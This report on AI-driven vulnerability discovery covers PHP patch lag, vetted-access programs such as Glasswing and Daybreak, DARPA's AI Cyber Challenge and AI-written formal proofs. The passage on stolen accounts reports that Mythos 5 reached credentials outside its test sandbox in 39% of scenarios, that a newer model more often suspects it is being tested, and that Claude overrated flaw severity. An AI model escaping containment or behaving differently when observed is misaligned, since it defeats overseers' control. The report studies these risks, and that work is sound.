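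Google's threat researchers found that the monthly rate of publicly disclosed flaws has doubled this year, according to the Center for AI Safety. Large companies can absorb such a rise. Pesoli and colleagues note that Mozilla repaired 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, and that the AI model Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws repaired in that month's version. Mozilla had the testing machinery, release engineers and money to make these repairs. An underfunded project using the same model would mostly end up with a longer list of unrepaired flaws.

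Many servers stayed vulnerable after PHP published fixes. Nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supports, some of them for years. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) explains that PHP released fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1 only as source code, so owners have to build the software themselves or find a vendor who will. Volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý supplied ready-made updates for older versions. By November 19, more than half of the servers exposed to the flaws still lacked the fix, according to data from the internet-scanning company Censys, cited by Cybernews. Censys counts over 50 million exposed servers, while Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* estimates two to five million, so the share is more useful than the total.

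A month after the fix, f from the earlier calculation was still below one half for PHP, even though the developers had repaired every flaw that Calif and Wiz reported. OpenAI has asked whether governments or operators should use a flaw to break into their own abandoned machines and repair them. This is an awkward question because a system that can do this safely for the owner could also break in for an intruder.

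Open models would have done little to relieve the bottleneck for PHP's developers, who already had some of the strongest closed models but lacked paid people with the time to choose among difficult repairs. Pesoli and colleagues argue that defenders cannot safely depend on a few closed providers for price, access and the ability to inspect what they use. That matters to a company that cannot send its code to an outside provider.

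### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

A few weeks before October's disclosures, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April 2026. In his view, GLM-5.3 was now as capable as Mythos, anyone had been able to download it for over a month, and little had changed. He expected existing kinds of incidents to become more frequent, but he did not expect a new kind of danger.

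In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after Black October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his forecast but admits to being nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" was a poor word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry maintains software. He still thinks some warnings were exaggerated, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's prediction of "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of Mythos. He gives more credit to those who predicted a period of instability.

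October's events do not refute Lambert. Researchers using closed models found the most alarming flaws, few break-ins followed, and owners caused much of the visible disruption by switching off their own sites as a precaution. Lambert reads the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. That is fair for Cloudflare, which had protections in place about nine hours before PHP's announcement, but less so for a small site running an old version of PHP.

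His forecast has two weaknesses, though. The first is that GLM-5.3 may not match Mythos Preview. Anthropic's tests put the two close at building exploits, but Irregular's longer simulated attacks suggested GLM-5.3 lagged by as much as eight months, and it failed Hacktron's PHP test. (Hacktron used the later Mythos 5.1, so its test does not compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview.) If GLM-5.3 is less capable in the skills that matter for attacks, its quiet release is weaker evidence of what an open Mythos would have done.

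The other is timing, since GLM-5.3's weights came out more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In between, defenders had used Mythos to repair hundreds of flaws in Firefox and report thousands elsewhere. If attackers had received Mythos in April, they would have searched software before defenders had done this work. The calm September therefore shows that releasing a model of roughly this ability was tolerable after defenders had a head start, which supports the delay as much as it supports open release.

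The PHP case offers a fairer test over the next few months. OpenAI presents it as an example of its "Defender's Window", the period when defenders can use the best models before attackers have equivalents. If the usual lag holds, an open model should match GPT-5.6 Sol by February 2027, and criminals could then adapt the PHP attack without a provider monitoring them. Many servers will probably still lack the October fix. If break-ins stay rare even then, the explanation that criminals lack good enough models will look wrong, and there will be much stronger evidence for Lambert's optimism than October provided.

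## Glasswing and Daybreak: advanced models for vetted defenders only

Defenders' head start before GLM-5.3's weights came out was partly deliberate. In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous to sell to everyone, so it gave the model to a few dozen organizations that maintain important software. Under this policy, called vetted access, the developer keeps the weights, checks who is asking, and lets approved users do work that its safeguards would otherwise block. Vetted access is the main alternative to open release. OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak.

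### How Glasswing grew

Anthropic announced the program on April 7 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Anthropic justified the restriction by describing flaws the model had found. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

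On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, choosing those whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic also predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

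In August, Anthropic began letting Enterprise plan customers without direct access to Mythos 5 have the model scan their code through Claude Security, a product that returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model toward an attack. A list of flaws in someone else's open-source program would still help an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

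On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given security professionals looser safeguards on its weaker models. The merged program has three tiers, and anybody with a paid account can now apply. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
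| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorized attacks and writing exploits | Organizations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Also attack tests on systems such as power grids and flight software | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

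Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access. Every tier bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results of Anthropic's test of the tiers, in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated attacks five times each. Without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34, about the same rate as with no safeguards. Defense Access therefore gives little help to someone who wants to carry out a whole attack. The test does not measure how often the safeguards interrupt honest defensive work, which was Hugging Face's problem in July. Anthropic warns that approved users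 will still run into some refusals.

Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although organizations can keep existing exemptions. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove a security company that offers the model to its own clients without separate approval.

### Daybreak and the models that refuse less

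OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026 with three levels of access to GPT-5.5, and CyberScoop described it as more open than Anthropic's program. On August 10, OpenAI replaced the two restricted levels (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Approved individuals and organizations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work with general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, or Daybreak Red, which offers models trained specifically for security research and testing.

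OpenAI measured how often its models answered the riskiest kinds of request, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model in Daybreak Red, answered 95%. Blue makes little difference here because it removes only the filters around the model, and the model's own training still leads it to refuse. The test does not measure how much Blue helps with less dangerous requests, such as reading logs or checking a fix.

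A more permissive model does not always do better work. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on an OpenAI test of finding flaws and reporting them clearly, probably because its reports were shorter. On ExploitGym, it did better at building attacks.

OpenAI checks applicants' identities, monitors use and requires legal statements about the purpose of the work. Since September 1, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key. A partner program lets security companies build OpenAI's models into their own products, which reaches defenders who would never apply for access themselves. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* says the program is open to firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco.

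### What the partners found and what they fixed

Anthropic reported in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by May 22. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic's October total covered more months and every level of severity. It included at least 129,000 verified flaws that partners found between April and July, and another 5,500 that Anthropic found by October in its own scans of open-source software. Across both groups, more than 33,000 flaws were serious.

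Partners counted the 129,000 themselves and classified their findings in different ways. The number comes from only 33 reports, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), and Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater. The program had about 200 members, so the reports cover roughly a sixth of them. For the total to be five times greater, the rest would have to have done nearly as well, but organizations with little to report were probably less likely to answer.

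Fewer than half of the partners gave a number for repairs, often because the work was unfinished. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports more than 9,300 patches by October, or 7% of all the flaws. Because of the missing counts, that share is a minimum, and nobody outside the companies can say what the true one is. Schneier's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* had responded to the May figures by complaining that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. The October figures only partly answer those complaints.

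Companies seem to repair their own code quickly. In the three weeks after Claude Security launched, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed to customers not having to wait for volunteers. They did this with Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, so some of the gains that people credit to restricted models did not require them.

Patching went much more slowly for open-source software. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic argued that it was still early, that some patches go unannounced, and that maintainers were overloaded, with several asking it to send reports more slowly. Judging by later figures, overload seems to have been the main cause. Anthropic reported that, as of May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities. By November, the share patched had doubled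 from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

Some of those reports probably should not have been sent to maintainers. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws reported by November without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers asked for everything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, examined 34 of the reports he had received and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

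Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has compared Anthropic's totals with its public ledger of individual findings. In November, he counted 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, compared with Anthropic's headline figure of 629. He also found that 28% of the ledger's entries were duplicates or had been withdrawn, and he questioned Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings that outside firms reviewed were real. Both percentages can be right, because Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it, but these duplicates don't help the maintainers who have to read them.

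Claude also exaggerated how serious the flaws were. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers. Garrity's criticism covers only Anthropic's open-source scans, not the partners' own code, where most of the 129,000 flaws were.

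### Who got a head start

Glasswing's first members had Mythos Preview for about 20 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, and some had started several weeks before the April announcement. Everyone else had less time. To see how much the difference matters, suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate from the day they get access, and each flaw takes the same time to confirm, fix and patch on users' machines. With a head start of H weeks and a shorter repair time of T weeks, they will have repaired a share 1 − T/H of the flaws found by the time the open model arrives.

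| Who | Access began | Head start over GLM-5.3's weights | Share dealt with if repair takes 2 weeks | Share if repair takes 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing members | April 7 | About 20 weeks | 90% | 50% |
| The 150 added organizations | June 2 at the earliest | Up to 12 weeks | 83% | 17% |
| Claude Security customers (scans only) | August 21 | About 1 week | 0% | 0% |
| Newly verified organizations and individuals | October 6 | None | 0% | 0% |

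Anthropic says maintainers take about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found. That average excludes flaws that are still unpatched and the time taken to install patches, which for many PHP servers has been more than a month. The table's steady rate is also a simplification. Defenders would do better than the table suggests if they found the easy flaws first, and worse if their reports piled up.

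By this measure, the program gave a useful head start to the companies that least needed help, and it opened to most other defenders only after the open model was available. Anthropic's June forecast implied that rivals would catch up between December 2026 and June 2027, but an open model came close on exploit tests in less than three months. GLM-5.3's weaker results on long attacks suggest that the forecast may have been about right for complete operations.

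The newcomers now have stronger models than Mythos Preview, so they are not too late for the next round. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months, an organization that gained access to Mythos 5.2 on its release in November 2026 will have a stronger model than any open one until some time between March and June 2027. There are still bugs for such a model to find. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, as saying that each round of work on Firefox had left fewer and subtler bugs, but that the new model roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found.

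From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them instead of 90. The company no longer expects a flaw to stay private for months, because another model is increasingly likely to find it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). A shorter deadline warns users sooner and puts pressure on slow companies, but it also exposes flaws that volunteers have not had time to fix. Anthropic will agree on longer schedules for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet protocol specifications. It says it includes a patch or workaround with its reports where it can.

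Each fix also opens a patch gap like the one Epoch AI exploited in Firefox, so the benefit of a head start depends on how quickly users install the fixes.

### Who is left out, and who decides

In April, vetted access to Mythos Preview mostly left out small maintainers, as critics of vetted access object, although maintainers could apply through a separate program for open-source projects. Since October, individual maintainers with a paid account have been able to get Defense Access by showing a government-issued photo ID and describing their work. Anthropic also offers eligible maintainers six free months of its most expensive personal plan and a free service that repeatedly scans critical projects. Prices have fallen too, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, once the free credits ran out, to the $8 and $40 listed in Anthropic's *Claude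 Mythos 5.2*.

These changes do little about the shortage of people. Anthropic's largest contributions are credits for using its models, including another $35 million in August for groups that secure open-source software. Groups can use the credits to produce more reports and draft patches, but not to pay people to review them. The $4 million in donations could pay reviewers, but at $150,000 a year each, it would employ about 27 people for one year, and Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects by May.

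Foreign governments and companies have a stronger complaint, because their access depends on US government decisions. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly got access in June (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). But that same month, a US export directive forced Anthropic to suspend its newest models. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) reports that the company first restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved American organizations. A European company that wants to run attack tests on a power grid under Specialized Access has to go through a review that includes the US government. Anthropic says that most infrastructure operators need only Defense Access, which involves no such review. That is probably right for daily work, but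 Defense Access would not protect them if Washington ordered another suspension.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that security companies fear falling behind competitors that have it. The laboratories also profit from selling the models they restrict. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the 150 organizations it added in June. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it chose them by need or by commercial value.

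Publishing the tiers and the evidence applicants must provide has made the choice less arbitrary. A small testing firm, for example, can see that it needs a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognized certificates. Applicants whom Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic still judges the second application. In April, the company suggested that an independent body might be ideal for such work in the medium term. Such a body would answer the objection better than published rules do, but it would need the power to make laboratories admit applicants they would rather refuse.

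### Stolen accounts and reckless defenders

What an attacker could gain by stealing an approved account depends on its tier. In Anthropic's test, the model completed 4 of 50 attacks with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access. A thief with a Defense account would therefore need about eight times as many attempts for the same number of successes, and most of those attempts would trigger a block that monitors could notice.

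The login rules limit this risk but do not remove it. Anthropic requires members to replace their software's access keys for the model at least every seven days, but an attacker as fast as the agents at Hugging Face could still use a stolen key for days. Anthropic will ban long-lived keys in Defense Access from December 15, 2026, and the higher tiers already require logins that a fake website cannot capture. An attacker who controls a defender's computer while the defender is logged in may still reach the model.

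Vetting also screens only people, not what the model does once they start it. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5, which Glasswing members received in June, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. However, Anthropic says the newer model suspects more often that it is being tested, which makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. Approved organizations therefore worked for five months with models that were much more likely to break containment than Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's accident in July shows that a careful organization can fail to notice when this happens.

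### Attackers with other models

Vetting cannot stop an attacker from using a model that someone else has published. GLM-5.3 was available through hosted services that refused no requests in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, so Anthropic's rules only limit access to abilities that open models still lack. Those abilities matter, as Hacktron's PHP test showed, but which abilities these are changes every few months, and no single laboratory can prevent that. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but Z.ai published a model with similar skill at building exploits.

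Keeping the strongest models closed still forces attackers to use weaker ones or disguise their requests to a provider that can ban them. An attacker who must wait five months for a tool does five months less damage with it, even if defenders fix nothing in the meantime.

### When vetted access beats open release

Vetted access works best when the organizations it admits can protect everyone else. A browser maker or cloud company can find a flaw, fix it and send the repair to hundreds of millions of users, who don't need access to the model themselves. For that kind of work, admitting 200 organizations may protect nearly as many people as admitting 200,000, without giving attackers the model. Anthropic's selection rule in June was sensible because it favored software that many others depend on.

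It does much less for defenders who have to use the model themselves, such as a hospital investigating a break-in or a company securing private software that no vendor maintains. As Hugging Face found, an open model that is several months behind can serve them better. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access helps organizations that apply in advance, but it would have been too slow for Hugging Face.

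Fixes also have to reach users before open models catch up. If maintainers need six months to write and distribute a fix and open models catch up in five, the first fix arrives a month too late. Finding more vulnerabilities then wouldn't make anyone safer on the day the open model arrives. Money for reviewers, automatic updates and better reports would help more than a stronger model.

The admitted group also has to grow early in the lag, because organizations that get the model in the first month can use most of that time. Organizations admitted after the open weights are released still have a better tool than attackers, but they have no head start on the flaws the open model can find.

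Where these conditions fail, vetted access mainly delays attackers in getting the capability. This is the likely outcome for the PHP servers whose owners have not installed October's fixes.

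## The AI Cyber Challenge and formal verification: defensive research given away

Under vetted access, a developer decides who may use its model. A government or laboratory can also do defensive research and give away the results, which benefits people who never use the model. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 and required the finalists to publish the systems they built. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written mathematical proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are code that many programs share. The two projects leave people with very different amounts of work after the AI has finished, which largely determines how much defenders gain when AI gets cheaper.

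### How the contest worked

Each team had to build a system that could find and repair flaws in real open-source software without human help. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran unattended for about 143 hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest written partly by organizers and finalists, reports that each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for AI models. The organizers planted 63 flaws in projects such as the download tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that they would not be in the models' training data.

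The scoring favored repairs. A patch that removed a flaw without breaking the program earned three to six points, depending on how early it arrived, while an input that triggered the flaw earned one or two. Organizers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from all the teams, so a patch that blocked only one way of reaching a flaw could fail. A team that got half of its submissions wrong lost only 6% of its score on that task. False reports are a greater burden on real maintainers, who have to read them.

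### What the systems found and what it cost

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early reports, such as The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), put the share found at 77% because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of those the teams found, of which they patched 80%. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%, though on different software.

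The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a set of slides from the event, shows that all 11 patches were for Java programs. The systems patched none of the six flaws in C, the language used for much of the internet's basic software. Maintainers had already found one of those six.

DARPA puts the average cost at $152 per task. The slides define this as the cost per success, and a success could be a triggering input, a patch, a correct judgment on a security alert, or a bundle linking several of these. One repaired flaw could therefore count as several successes. The teams spent $359,000 and patched 54 distinct flaws, planted and real, or about $6,600 per flaw. That overstates what a single team would spend, since several teams often repaired the same flaw, but it is a better guide than $152 to the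 cost of a finished repair.

AI models accounted for $82,000 of the spending, and most of the rest went on computing. Even free open models would have cut the total by less than a quarter.

The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and the security company Theori with 210.7. Team Atlanta gained much of that lead after the other two systems stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability and accuracy decided the result. Several of them are from Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but their tests support the conclusion. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 flaws without any AI. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced correct patches for 33 when the testers gave it the input that triggered each flaw, for about $120 in model fees.

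Claude Code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Open models trail the best closed ones by well under a year, so the best open models should now be able to repair about half of these flaws too. Checking the repairs is still expensive. Some patches passed every automatic test but were wrong, so two people reviewed each patch. Reviewing the patches from Claude Code and a second tool took two person-weeks. At $100 an hour, that is about $8,000, more than 20 times the $341 in model fees for both tools.

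### Open systems built on closed models

To compete in the final and accept prizes, teams had to agree to release their systems, according to DARPA (2024). Four were available on the day DARPA announced the winners, and it promised the rest within weeks. The downloads contain only the software that organizes the work, not the AI models that do much of the reasoning. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supplied credits for their models. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that Theori mainly used Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Users need either an account with a closed provider, which can refuse requests, as happened with Hugging Face, or another model to substitute.

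Replacing the closed models with open-weight ones should be fairly easy. Five of the seven systems send their requests through LiteLLM, which works with many AI models. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models, broke the work into small steps that cheaper ones could handle, and still came second. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the final with an open-weight model, though one would directly test whether defenders can do this work without a closed provider.

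Most of the known use of the systems since the final has been by the teams that built them. DARPA offered the teams another $1.4 million to work on important open-source software, with up to $10,000 per project. By the time the program ended in March 2026, they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reports. If DARPA paid out the full amount, that was about $17,000 per flaw. DARPA also rewarded teams for working with maintainers, so the number of flaws alone is a poor measure of the program's value. There appears to be no public count of outside organizations that run the systems, so it is unclear whether publishing the code has led to widespread use.

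### A proof that a machine can check

Testing shows that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. A function that reads a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 584 years. Formal verification replaces the tests with one proof that covers every input. The proof requires a specification, which states precisely what the program must or must not do, and a mathematical model of the machine that runs the program.

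Suppose a program reads a whole number n, from 0 upward, and copies n bytes into a space that holds 100. The specification is that the program never writes outside that space. The program stops if n is greater than 100, and otherwise writes to positions 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to n − 1. The proof goes like this:

- The program never writes to a position higher than n − 1.
- After the check, n is at most 100.
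- The highest position is therefore 99, the last one in the space.

This holds for every n. If the programmer had mistakenly typed 101 in the check, the highest position could be 100, one past the end. The proof would then fail at the last step, which would help locate the bug.

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, a person or an AI model writes each step of a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. This check is mechanical, even though the proof may have taken years to find. Because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap, it doesn't matter whether the author is careless, dishonest or a machine. A model can therefore be useful even if it produces a thousand bad proofs and only one good one.

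Mathematics provides an extreme example. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that, with Claude's help, he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the nonprofit that develops Lean said a day later that it had run the proof through the checker and had "full confidence" in it. The checker could contain a bug, so programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in another.

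A mathematician can read the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis and confirm that a proof addresses the right question. Software is harder to check this way because a full description of what a program should do can be as long as the program itself.

Experts had verified cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems with proof assistants before AI could help, but Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that even they found the work slow and error-prone. The article found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but still needed a human "project manager" to guide the whole proof.

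### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

The October project needed far less human guidance, partly because its specifications already existed in another form. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a verification company. All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software and also supplied the testing tools for DARPA's final. Each OSS-Fuzz test implies that no input should make the program crash. Claude turned these tests into formal specifications and wrote the proofs, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*.

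The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. They establish that for inputs under 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). No human reviewer could read that much, so Rocq checked the proofs.

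Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. One was a counter error that could make a program write outside its memory while decompressing a file. Another, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a combination that random testing would be very unlikely to reach. Claude fixed the bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

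Anthropic is describing its own product, but that matters less here than for counts of flaws, because anyone with the proofs and specifications can run the checker and confirm the proofs without trusting Claude or Anthropic.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable result with an open-weight model. But using a weaker model matters less for proofs than for most security work, because a finished proof is just as reliable whichever model wrote it. If a closed model proves a given step in one of every two attempts and an open model in one of ten, the open model needs five times as many attempts. In the research tests by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a twentieth as much per task as Claude Opus 4.7, so a defender could afford the extra attempts. More attempts do not help with steps that the open model can never prove, and nobody has measured how many such steps real software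 contains.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property in the specification. An image decoder that always returned a blank picture would satisfy a specification that only forbids crashing. Anthropic's proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers or phones use, running on a simplified model of Linux. They do not cover the versions of the same libraries on most people's machines, or errors that appear only when several parts of a program run at once. One of the two PHP2Shell flaws arose when PHP ran out of memory partway through a request, so a proof would have caught it only if the model of the machine allowed memory to run out.

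Somebody also has to decide what the program should do. Sundararajan, who works on formal verification, calls this "intent capture", meaning that people still have to judge whether the formal version matches what the developers wanted. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz describes startups such as Axiom and Logical Intelligence that want to verify the world's software with AI, and points out that designers cannot foresee everything users will do with a program.

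A test Anthropic published in December suggests that good specifications are scarce. Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known logic bugs, errors in which a program breaks one of its own rules, often without crashing. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that with only the code, the model found eight by writing informal correctness proofs, which no machine checks, and 11 by reviewing the code. When the researchers also gave it the rule each bug broke, it found all 21 with proofs and 20 by review.

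This probably overstates the value of specifications. The researchers knew which rule each bug broke, so supplying that rule also narrowed the model's search. A maintainer would have to write many rules that the code already follows. Recent Claude models had also memorized most of the older bugs in training, but memorization could help with or without the rule, so it does not explain the jump.

AI models can write specifications when somebody has already described the task. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarizes research, reports a May 2026 result in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a benchmark's problems, although the benchmark's own scoring accepted only 81.3%. Old software often lacks a description of what it should do, and its users may depend on behavior that nobody intended.

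### Which defensive research gains most

Cheaper AI mainly reduces the cost of producing a result. Suppose a repair costs $90 to produce and $10 to check. If AI makes production 100 times cheaper, the total falls from $100 to $10.90. If production and checking had cost $50 each, the total would fall only to $50.50. Defensive research therefore gains most when its results, unlike vaccines, are cheap to check.

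Defenses are usually harder to check than attacks. Youqian Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified 1,162 papers cited in 16 reviews of research on attacking and protecting AI systems, and found 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper. One reason Zhang gives is that an attack has to work only once, while reviewers expect a defense to withstand many different attacks. The papers are about AI systems, but the same difference applies to ordinary software. A formal proof is an exception because the proof checker's kernel can confirm that a claim holds for every input.

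The result should also be of little use to attackers, or the gain for defenders will be partly offset. A few parties should be able to install it for many users, because otherwise the work of thousands of separate installations will use up the savings.

| Defensive work | Cheap to check? | Little use to attackers? | Can a few install it for many? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated patching | Partly | Only once users update | Yes, for shared software |
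| Verified rewriting of old code | Proof yes, specification no | Mostly | Yes, for shared libraries |
| Removing exposed code | Mostly | Mostly | Yes, for shared software |
| Log analysis | Partly | Yes | No |

Automated patching is fast. Teams in DARPA's final took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. But people still have to catch wrong patches that pass software tests, and each published patch opens a patch gap like the one in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment. Patching therefore does well on this test only when updates reach users quickly, and many PHP servers were not updated quickly.

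Verified rewriting means replacing old code with a new version and proving that the new version is sound. The strongest evidence comes from Claude's work on the corrected libraries, but that work repaired existing code, and there is less evidence for replacing whole programs. A rewriter can avoid writing a full specification by requiring the new code to behave the same as the old code on every input that does not cause a memory error. The new code would then keep the old code's logic errors. The finished proof is of almost no use to attackers, but they could try to prove the old code safe and look for the place where the proof fails.

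Proofs also used to take work to maintain. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes code he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was still right, but its proof no longer passed in a newer version of the proving tool. Repairing the proof would have taken him several days, so he gave the job to an AI agent. His company, AdaCore, sells verification tools, but the example is plausible because the tool can check the repaired proof automatically.

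Removing exposed code is simpler than either. Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to strangers, and it found nearly 500 problems, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, people could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, though the feature was off by default. OpenSSH's next version made about 20% of the code unreachable without logging in. A change like this protects against undiscovered flaws, and a maintainer can test whether the code is still reachable. The main danger is breaking a feature that somebody uses.

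Log analysis does worst. A person can check a claim about an attack against the log entry behind it, but confirming that the model missed nothing means reading the rest of the logs. The results are of little use to other attackers, but they protect mainly one victim, and the next must analyze its own logs. Yet Hugging Face needed an open model for this work, because no laboratory could do it once with a closed model and share the result.

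## Automated alignment researchers: what outsiders could do with them

Alignment research tries to make AI models behave as their developers and users intend, for instance by not lying to them. Like the security work in DARPA's contest, it gains most from automation where people can easily check the results. Supporters of open release argue that safety researchers at universities, nonprofits and public institutes need research-automating models to keep pace with the AI laboratories. These researchers could use an open-weight model to propose and run experiments, or they could study the model itself. Published evidence is much stronger for studying open models than for using them as researchers.

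### Ten faults that a test can score

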